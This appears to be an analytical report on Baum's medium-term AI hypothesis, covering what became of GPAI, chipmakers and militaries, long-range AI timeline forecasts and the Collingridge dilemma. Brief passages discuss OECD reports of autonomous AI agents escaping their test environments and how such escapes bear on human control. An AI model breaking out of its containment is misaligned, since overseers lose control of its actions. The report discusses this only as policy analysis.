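Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is some intermediate period in which AI and related social issues are important from both the presentist and the futurist perspective. On the empirical reading, actual presentists and futurists consider the period important, or would if they thought about it. On the normative reading, they should, given what they already value. Baum considers the empirical reading ultimately more important because he wants to reconcile actual presentists and futurists. Testing it would require asking them, which he left for later research, so his paper mostly argues for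 the normative reading.

Baum assumes that presentists' interest does not stop abruptly where the near term ends. Near-term AI is marked by a clear path to completion, but paths can be more or less clear, so this interest may fade gradually. Some presentists also care more about an issue than about a particular technology. For example, those who oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians have reason to care about later AI that might be able to. Baum thinks other issues, such as social justice and transport, have to be checked one at a time to see whether the same holds.

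Futurists have a simpler reason to study the medium term. If the long term begins with human-level AI, people will design and build that AI during the medium term. Futurists should therefore care most about the years just before it arrives, and about earlier years only as far as they influence the result.

Presentists and futurists share a subject only if their interests overlap in time, which depends on continuity between present and future AI. Baum describes two forms this continuity could take. Human-level AI might grow out of techniques like today's, so both camps would be studying the same technology. Or the social issues might carry over. For example, an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target worries presentists, and the same weapon could contribute to an arms race towards human-level AI, which worries futurists.

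Without enough continuity there would be what Baum calls a "dead zone", a period too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. He sketched it with a falling curve of presentist interest and a rising curve of futurist interest, and acknowledged that he had no particular basis for their shape. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose presentists' interest halves with every five years from today, futurists' interest halves with every five years before human-level AI, and neither camp studies a period once its interest has dropped below an eighth. Interest reaches an eighth after fifteen years, so presentists study the next fifteen years and futurists study the last fifteen before human-level AI. The two periods overlap if human-level AI arrives within thirty years. If it arrives in forty, in 2066, presentists stop at 2041 and futurists start at 2051, so the second half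 of the ten-to-twenty-year window would lie in the dead zone.

The numbers are arbitrary, but later arrival lengthens the dead zone for any pair of curves that fall with distance. Baum allows for an exception in which AI needs only one more breakthrough, which takes many decades, and techniques and issues hardly change in the meantime. He thinks a long medium term would more likely have less continuity.

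The dead zone is a lack of interest in the period, not a lack of importance. A biased benefits system in 2045 would hurt claimants just as much if nobody in 2026 had thought the year worth studying. Baum allows for this, saying that the medium term can matter in its own right, whatever the two camps think. The bigger weakness in his case is that half of it depends on the continuity of AI techniques, and he left his section on techniques as a placeholder because he is not a computer scientist. He examined the social half in four areas, and events since 2020 allow a partial check of each.

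### Governance institutions

Baum found strong support for the hypothesis in governance institutions, because they tend to outlast the circumstances in which they were created. His main example was a body that Canada and France proposed in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Its early documents covered privacy, jobs and human rights, with no sign of interest in human-level AI. Baum thought it might take up long-term issues later if people who cared about them took part. He compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, and said it might be similarly durable.

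GPAI lasted four years as a separate initiative. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes what went wrong. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, but centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in charge. To attract members, the organisers had let them expect to pay little or to contribute in kind, which made the budget unstable and led to frequent staff turnover. The experts believed they had joined to recommend policy, while the governments wanted them to supply practical tools. The first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel that GPAI resembled, so the initiative had to drop its original name, the International Panel on AI, when the United States joined.

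In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries founded in 1961. OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, membership has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, and GPAI's council met in New Delhi in February 2026. New member countries now pay €20,000 a year. If all 46 countries paid that much, they would raise €920,000, while Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year. GPAI probably survived because it merged with an older organisation.

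Baum was right that something would last, though GPAI kept only its name and most of its members and lost its independence and original mission. His hope that long-term issues would get onto the agenda has also partly come true, at least at the OECD, which hosts GPAI. In December 2026 the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* discussed autonomous agents that escape their test environments, a topic far from the concerns of 2018. Still, six years is a short test of a claim about institutions that may have to last for decades.

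### Cooperation among developers

Baum's second area was collective action, where all developers would be better off if they cooperated but each gains by not cooperating. For example, every company might prefer that everyone test new models for longer, yet each might cut its own tests short to release first. Social scientists have found three broad solutions: government regulation, private ownership of the resource at stake, and self-organising by the community involved. Baum thought that, throughout the medium term, governments would probably not accept a global regime with the power to halt projects, and that even a modest treaty might not be achievable. Overall, he considered the prospects for cooperation unclear.

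Baum's main example of self-organising was the Partnership on AI, in which companies and civil society groups discuss how to develop AI responsibly. In 2018 it announced its first Chinese member, the search company Baidu. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said that any discussion of AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation". Baum took the news as a sign that a body whose members included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch could still reach beyond the West.

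Baidu left the Partnership on AI within weeks of his paper's publication. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, reported that the company gave financial reasons and was discussing a renewal, while outside experts pointed to growing tension between the United States and China. The Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* lists neither Baidu nor any other Chinese AI developer among its partners. It does list Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. Such groups can keep researchers in the two countries talking, but they cannot agree to test the leading Chinese models for longer because they do not build them. Among major American developers, the list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not Anthropic.

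Private ownership works best for resources such as forests, whose owners can charge for access and have a reason to keep them healthy. Access to AI software is hard to restrict. Chip factories are easier to control because they are large and cannot move, so Baum considered whether their owners might demand cooperation from the developers who buy the most advanced chips. He doubted they would, since most of the benefit would go to other people. But he expected the chip companies to last, and named Intel, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

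All four are still major companies, though their relative positions have changed a lot. SK hynix has overtaken Samsung, which had been South Korea's most valuable company since 2000. James (2026), in *SK hynix passes Samsung as South Korea's most valuable company*, attributes this to demand for high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips use. Roach (2026), in *AMD beats Intel to the trillion-dollar club as stock price soars*, reports that AMD reached a trillion-dollar valuation before its old rival Intel. In November 2026 TSMC was worth $1.86 trillion, making it the seventh most valuable company in the world and the largest outside the United States, according to a ranking by the Taiwanese news outlet SETN, *全球50大企業洗牌！*.

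Baum's list covered manufacturers, so it excluded Nvidia, which designs chips and has other companies make them. But Nvidia's absence shows that the company with the most influence over AI hardware did not have to be a manufacturer. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for 93% of the revenue. Nvidia was founded in 1993, so in 2020 it was easy to predict that it would survive, but much harder to predict how important it would become. The same is likely to be true of the companies that matter in 2040. The profits also strengthen Baum's doubts about private ownership, because a supplier that earns this much by selling more chips has a strong reason not to ration them.

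### Whether research towards human-level AI pays

Baum's third area was corporate development. His verdict here depended on whether research and development aimed at long-term, human-level AI would bring short-term profits, which he calls "AGI profit–R&D synergy". If it did, companies would have a financial reason to press ahead even when the public interest called for caution. Baum could not say whether it would, because the answer depended on technical details of how AI would approach human level, which he considered beyond the scope of his paper.

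In 2019, most of the funding for AI research seemed to come from sources other than the research itself. Parson and colleagues observed that several leading firms were so rich and secure in their existing markets that they could afford speculative research not closely tied to any product. They also noted that one major developer, OpenAI, was a non-profit, but said the practical effect of this was not yet evident. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both work towards highly general AI, have sold access to one generation of models while building the next. Their research brings in revenue long before anyone agrees that it has reached human level.

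Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter, which other organisations spent mostly on equipment for AI. Some of that equipment runs ordinary services and has little to do with human-level AI. The revenue also goes to Nvidia rather than to AI developers, who can take in billions from customers and spend more than that on the next model. Baum's definition leaves open whose profits count. Hardware suppliers are certainly making profits, but developers profit only if sales of their current models can cover the cost of the next ones.

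Baum feared that AI companies might respond to the threat of regulation as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had, by paying nominally independent think tanks to spread doubt about the risks. The more that research towards human-level AI earns, the more reason a company would have to do this. That incentive may not require profits, however, because fast-growing sales attract investors even while a company loses money, and those investors then expect it to keep growing.

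The revenue supports the medium-term AI hypothesis itself. The models that now raise presentist questions about jobs and privacy are also the ones that developers are improving in the hope of reaching human-level AI. Baum's argument depended on this continuity of technology, which he could describe only as a possibility in 2020.

### Militaries

Baum found some support for the hypothesis in his fourth area, militaries and national security communities. The US Department of Defense had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, for a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI). US military research agencies were funding a few academic AGI projects, and Singapore's main defence research agency had a small AGI group. None of these looked like the major strategic programme that some futurists imagined.

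He also thought that armed forces could argue for caution, since they want to avoid weapons that behave unexpectedly. The JASON report listed reliability, accountability and similar qualities as a major concern, and a possible obstacle to using modern AI in lethal systems. But military restraint depends heavily on peace. Baum recounts an interview in which Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research was asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons. Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He was referring to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The United States had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, and it changed its mind immediately after the attack.

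Baum expected advanced militaries to stay involved in AI. This was a safe prediction, and it has held. The Chinese armed forces, for example, are turning towards AI under the current five-year plan. It is still unclear whether militaries will lead the development of human-level AI, since companies have built the best-known systems so far. Schuette's reply also suggests a limit on what we can learn from military policies written in 2026, because a government may follow its rules on autonomous weapons for fifteen years and then drop them soon after a war starts.

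### Does "under human control" still mark a boundary?

Parson and colleagues define the medium term as ending when people no longer largely direct AI. They warned in 2019 that it might be unclear how much control people have in practice over particular uses of AI, and that the details would matter a lot. AI agents have since made this ambiguity common. When Anthropic's newest model spent 30 hours on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people had set the task but did not choose each step.

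An AI can work unsupervised for a long time without people losing control of it. A manager who leaves an employee alone for a week is still in charge if the employee does what the manager asked and would stop if told to. On this view, the theorem-proving model falls well within Parson and colleagues' medium term.

The escapes from test environments that the OECD describes are harder to place. An agent that breaks out may be trying to finish the task it was given, by a route its developers meant to block, rather than pursuing an aim of its own. In that case, people chose the goal but lost control of how the agent pursued it. Parson and colleagues require only that people control AI "to a substantial degree", so such an escape arguably belongs to the medium term as well. Their boundary would then put a well-behaved agent and one that has escaped its test in the same period, although a regulator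 would want to treat them very differently.

Control can also fade without any incident. Suppose the law requires an official to approve every decision of the national benefits system, and each official receives a thousand cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 29 seconds per case. The officials formally decide, but in practice they will mostly approve whatever the system proposes, and there will be no particular day on which they lost control. A hospital might keep real control over its AI for years after the benefits office had lost it.

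Human control is a poor marker for the end of a period, because people will lose it at different times in different places, and sometimes regain it. It is more useful to ask who could stop a particular system in a particular use, and how soon they would notice a reason to. These questions apply at any level of capability, so they don't require agreement on when AI has reached human level, as some definitions do.

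### If human-level AI arrives before 2036

Baum's medium term ends when human-level AI arrives, which some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, think will more likely than not happen before 2036. If it arrives in 2032, the medium term would last another five or six years from December 2026. With the invented numbers used earlier for the dead zone, both camps would be interested in that whole period. Baum's hypothesis would then be true, but only of years that end before the ten-to-twenty-year window opens.

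If human-level AI already existed by 2036, futurists would need a different reason to study 2036 to 2046. Baum argues that they care about the medium term because it shapes human-level AI. They would instead be interested in what the AI was doing during those years. Presentists could still ask about weapons, jobs and courts, but the answers would depend on systems that many of them had considered too speculative to discuss.

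Early arrival of human-level AI would also weaken the evidence from durable institutions. Baum relied on them to connect the near term with the start of the long term, but he added that once human-level AI exists, it becomes harder to predict much of anything, including what form governance will take. The climate panel has lasted since 1988 and the OECD since 1961. Their survival shows that institutions can last through several decades of ordinary change, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with machines that could do their staff's work.

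Parson and colleagues' criterion could still apply inside the window. Human-level AI might, for example, arrive in 2032 and spend the next decade deciding benefit claims and buying grain on instructions from ministers and companies. The medium term would then still be under way in 2040 by Parson and colleagues' criterion, but by Baum's it would have ended in 2032.

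## What forecasts can say about AI ten to twenty years ahead

Conditions from 2036 to 2046 will depend heavily on whether transformative AI arrives before 2036. Nobody can say for certain whether it will, but forecasters can give probabilities, and planners can learn something from these even where the forecasters disagree. It is harder to know how far to trust the probabilities, because people have rarely tested forecasts made this far ahead.

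### The argument for broad timelines

In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that gives serious weight to both arrival next year and arrival decades from now.

Ord starts from the disagreement among experts. Amodei thought genius-level AI almost certain by 2030, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Such experts respond to evidence and still disagree. Anyone who is sure of the early 2030s must believe that those who expect 2045 are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks this belief is unreasonable when the people dismissed are epistemic peers, people about as well informed and as good at reasoning as oneself, because in a dispute between peers the other person has the better judgment about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge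 all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

Most of these experts are also individually unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal. In Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from the same year, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers from the top AI conferences about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined 80% intervals ran from years to centuries. Averaging the distributions of experts who are individually unsure and also disagree with each other produces a very broad distribution.

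*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both sources of uncertainty in a panel, known as LEAP, that regularly forecasts the development and use of AI. Across all its questions, the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variance. This supports Ord's second premise in particular. Even if the experts settled every dispute, they would still be quite unsure, because standard deviation is the square root of variance, and halving the variance would reduce it by only about 29%.

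The strength of the first premise depends on who counts as a peer. An employee of an AI company may have seen results that outsiders have not, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the employee is better informed or just influenced by colleagues' enthusiasm. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and said that deferring to other experts hardly changed this figure, which already came from talking to a wide range of people. That seems a fair answer to Ord, though a forecaster who puts half the probability more than five years away also has fairly broad timelines.

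Another critic thought Ord's markers for transformative AI were each vague and too different from one another. People may argue for years about whether AI "could take over", as they already do about whether AGI exists. It is also hard to tell whether someone out of work is permanently unemployable.

Ord agreed that the markers are vague and could be met at different times. He kept them because he wants to know the date by which work on AI must have had its effect, and he knew of no precise definition that would match that date. A forecaster who asked about 99% of remote jobs would need a second forecast of how that milestone relates to the deadline, and would also have trouble with the last 1%, some of which people might keep for humans because of legal responsibility.

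This is a good reply for planning purposes, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to check in 2040 whether Ord was right. Organisers of forecasting contests deal with the problem by appointing a judge. A 2022 tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and LEAP has asked its members when most of them will agree that it does. These forecasts can be scored, but the dates include the time the judges take to decide.

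### Before, inside and after the window

Ord's own median date for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Counted from March 2026, that means a 10% chance that it arrives by 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126. He also gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. A smooth curve through these points puts roughly 45% of the probability before December 2036, a little under 20% in the ten years after that, and over a third beyond then. The last two figures depend a lot on the shape of the curve.

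Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, giving a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The third term ends in January 2037, a few weeks after the ten-to-twenty-year window opens, so Kokotajlo put about 76% on arrival before the window. His 80% interval ends some time after 2050, so at least 10 of the remaining 24 percentage points lie beyond 2050, leaving at most 14 for the window. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the distribution.

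LEAP gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a very good professional, at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

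Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The table's figures for dates in the window are approximate because they are estimated from these three.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Before December 2036 | December 2036 to December 2046 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | About 45% | About 18% | About 37% |
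| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 76% | At most 14% | At least 10% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | About 15% | About 18% | About 67% |

The rows concern different events, but in each of them less than a fifth of the probability falls inside the window. The forecasters mostly disagree about whether the arrival will come before or after it. Kokotajlo thinks such AI will most likely have existed for some time by 2040, while the median LEAP expert thinks it most likely will not have arrived by then. A study that assumed arrival within the window would be choosing one of the less likely cases on all three forecasts.

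LEAP has also forecast AI's effects in 2040 directly, which avoids the question of when AGI arrives. The panel used statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

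Levels 9 and 10 together get 35%. Both would count as transformative by Karnofsky's definition, which uses the agricultural revolution as one benchmark. The same panel gives only about a 20% chance that its members will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is an average and the other comes from medians, but the gap suggests that many experts think AI could remake society before their colleagues agree that it has reached human level.

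### What moved during 2026

Experts who answered LEAP in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their expected level for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were modest and came before the year's most startling report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on deep access to the company. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and automation by AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged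 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much more research labour would be needed to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace, and Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times. Cotra then allows for the easiest ideas running out and arrives at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12.

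Each improvement in AI uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the speed-up will compound only if AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find. If it does compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but one year's doubling isn't enough evidence to tell whether it will.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had revised its forecasts several times before METR's report. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the project reported only slightly shorter timelines and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's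 human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. According to a reader's comment under an earlier AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo's previous figure for that milestone was 23%.

METR's report surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. One of their new forecasts uses the same model but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. It therefore relies on unusual results from a model that the forecasters themselves think is wrong somewhere. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which lends the forecast some support, although several of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's.

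The revision changes the forecast for ten to twenty years ahead less than its size suggests. Kokotajlo had already placed about 76% of his probability before 2037, so most of what he added to 2027 probably came from 2028 to 2036. Even if he had become certain that such AI would arrive before 2037, his probability for that period would have risen by only about 24 points.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took this advice, AI that was technically possible in 2027 might first appear in the 2030s or 2040s. Forecasts of what engineers could do therefore differ from forecasts of what will happen, and the difference may well grow as more people believe the former.

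### The record of long-range forecasts

There is very little evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project looked for some in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) but learned little from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to judge. For example, almost any outcome could satisfy a hypothetical prediction that computers will "play a major role" in schools by 1990. Forecasters had also rarely attached probabilities and had usually left no simple baseline for comparison.

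The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had better records to work with. Their *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023) scores forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and shifts in national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise had not helped with shorter-term forecasts.

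So forecasts made decades ahead can show some skill, but skill on one subject doesn't imply skill on another. AI is also hard to compare with borders, because most borders stay where they are in most years, and a forecaster who predicts no change will usually be right. The same prediction about AI would have been wrong almost every year since 2016.

Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about larger matters in a tournament where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in several stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025 (If Anyone Builds It, *When is this worrisome sort of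 AI going to be developed?*).

One miss proves little, because about one in 43 of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will happen. But most misses since then have been in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

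The worst miss was a forecast for a date beyond the ten-to-twenty-year window. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, and their median was about 2054, thirty years away. In 2025 the experts in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, less than two years after the researchers made their estimates, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, which its AI agents had found.

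These errors are not independent, so they don't show that every forecast about AI should move earlier. Olympiad medals, FrontierMath scores and the Millennium problem all depend on how fast AI learned mathematics, so in a sense the forecasters made the same mistake several times. Todd also records that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on national output or employment by now. A question about society in 2040 is more like that question than one about a benchmark score.

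People who forecast well over months won't necessarily forecast well over decades. Someone who forecasts three months ahead can make hundreds of predictions, see the results and correct bad habits, while someone who forecasts twenty years ahead will see perhaps two rounds of results in a career. Short-range questions also mostly test how well people estimate small departures from the present. Over twenty years, a single wrong assumption, such as whether AI can do its own research, can make all of a forecaster's answers unreliable.

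Long-range AI forecasts have been unstable. *If Anyone Builds It* reports when the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected the first truly general AI. In 2021 the community's estimate was 2049, in 2022 it was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033. In two years, the estimate moved from three years after the ten-to-twenty-year window (2036 to 2046) to three years before it.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records similar changes in one person's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It later returned to 2030, before the latest revision. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but if they can see that their revisions usually go one way, they should shift their current forecast partway in that direction.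 With so few revisions, it is hard to tell a bias from a run of real surprises.

### Ten years of doubling

Many recent forecasts start from a trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR measures this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. It defines a task's length as the time people take to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. METR calls this the model's "time horizon", but this report uses "task length" to avoid confusion with how far ahead a forecast looks.

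METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196 days over the long run, which METR rounds to 7 months, and every 130.8 days, or a little over 4 months, since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months.

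Over ten years, a doubling every 7 months gives about 17 doublings and increases the task length about 145,000-fold, while a doubling every 4 months gives 30 doublings and increases it about a billion-fold. The two rates look fairly similar on a chart of the last three years, but after ten years the results differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

Rounding also affects the result. METR's doubling time of 196 days is about 6.4 months, and using the exact number of days instead of 7 months gives ten-year growth of about 390,000-fold, more than twice as much. METR's original estimate of the long-run doubling time had an uncertainty range of 162 to 223 days. Over ten years, that means growth of about 85,000-fold at the slow end and about 6 million-fold at the fast end.

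An error in today's task length affects the forecast far less than an error in the doubling time. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If task length doubles every 7 months, this would shift the whole curve by only about eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would make little difference to a forecast for next year. Over ten years, though, doubling times 10% above and below 7 months would give 49,000-fold and 540,000-fold growth respectively.

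The results also stop making sense before 2036, so the trend gives no usable forecast for 2036 to 2046. In May 2026 METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. Growth of 145,000-fold would raise this to about 225 years of full-time human work by 2036, and growth of a billion-fold would raise it to more than a million and a half years. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the measure may lose its meaning once AI can do tasks that take a person a year, because people can perhaps split even very hard problems into pieces of that size. From Mythos Preview's level, AI would reach year-long tasks in 2029 at the faster rate and in 2031 at the slower one.

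The measurements are already noisy near the top of the scale. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would handle tasks of about 24 hours with 50% success. By early March, Cotra called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

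Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If these ratios stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark by about three years at the slower doubling rate and under two years at the faster one, which would hardly matter for 2040. But Naam reports that the gap has been growing, which means that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, so the lag would keep getting longer.

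The AI Futures Project has lost some confidence in task length for a different reason. Nobody knows what length would amount to full automation of coding. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed (the part above 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean full automation. The extra speed would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in about May 2028. This is a better use of a trend because it has a stated endpoint and runs for less than two years. But it depends on programmers' own estimates of their speed, which may be too high, and it ends long before 2036.

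Exponential trends end when something they depend on runs out. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets and can't expand as quickly. To extrapolate to 2040, a forecaster has to predict every such limit and every new technique that gets round one, so the forecast depends much more on those guesses than on the trend.

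### What is easier to foresee

Some facts about 2036 to 2046 are nearly settled because the processes behind them are slow. Everyone who will be at least 20 in December 2046 has already been born. A child born this month will turn 18 in December 2044. An official who is 40 now will be 54 in 2040 and may by then run a department. Migration can change how many adults a single country has, but no discovery can raise the world's number of 30-year-olds in 2046 above the number of children who are about 10 now.

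Deaths are less certain, and AI might affect them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the LEAP experts' median forecasts for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The forecasts for 2050 are 1.65 million deaths if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The difference, 1.15 million, is about 2% of the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Population forecasts could therefore be roughly right even if their assumptions about AI were quite wrong, unless AI greatly lengthened life or caused a catastrophe.

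Durable equipment allows similar forecasts. The B-52H bomber, for example, should still be flying in 2046. Most AI chips installed this year will probably be scrapped before 2036, but their buildings and power lines could last until 2046. This year's grid connections might therefore be a better guide than current AI models to where large data centres will be in 2040.

Forecasts can also use dates that are already set. The United States is due to elect presidents in November 2036, 2040 and 2044, and a twenty-year bond that a government sells this month will fall due in December 2046. These dates are much more certain than any forecast of who will win the elections or what the repaid money will buy.

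Construction times are the least reliable of these regularities. A large power station can take ten years to plan, license and build, so one that nobody has yet proposed is unlikely to supply much electricity in the next ten years. But if AI doubled the rate of technological progress in 2030, builders might work much faster, and governments might feel pressed to license faster too. Unlike the ages of the population, which a planner can rely on whatever AI does, a ten-year construction schedule depends partly on AI not changing construction very much.

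## Why some early decisions last

An intervention point is a decision or period at which a feasible action would make a lasting difference to later developments. Someone has to be able to influence the decision while it is still open, and has to know which outcome to aim for. Even if a power line will still be standing in 2046, arguing about its route this year is worthwhile only if a different route would change something that matters later.

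### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

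Collingridge studied tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, all of which had proved hard to change. Such projects take a long time to build, come in large units, cost a lot up front and rely on specialised infrastructure. A data centre with its own power station has all four features, unlike a chatbot's tone of voice, which has none of them.

He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners who fear shortages assume generous growth in demand and build for it. Plentiful supply then encourages people to use more, and demand grows as forecast. The same could happen with electricity for AI. If utilities build for the demand that AI companies now predict, the spare power may attract the data centres that make the prediction come true. By 2040 the prediction would then look better than it deserved to.

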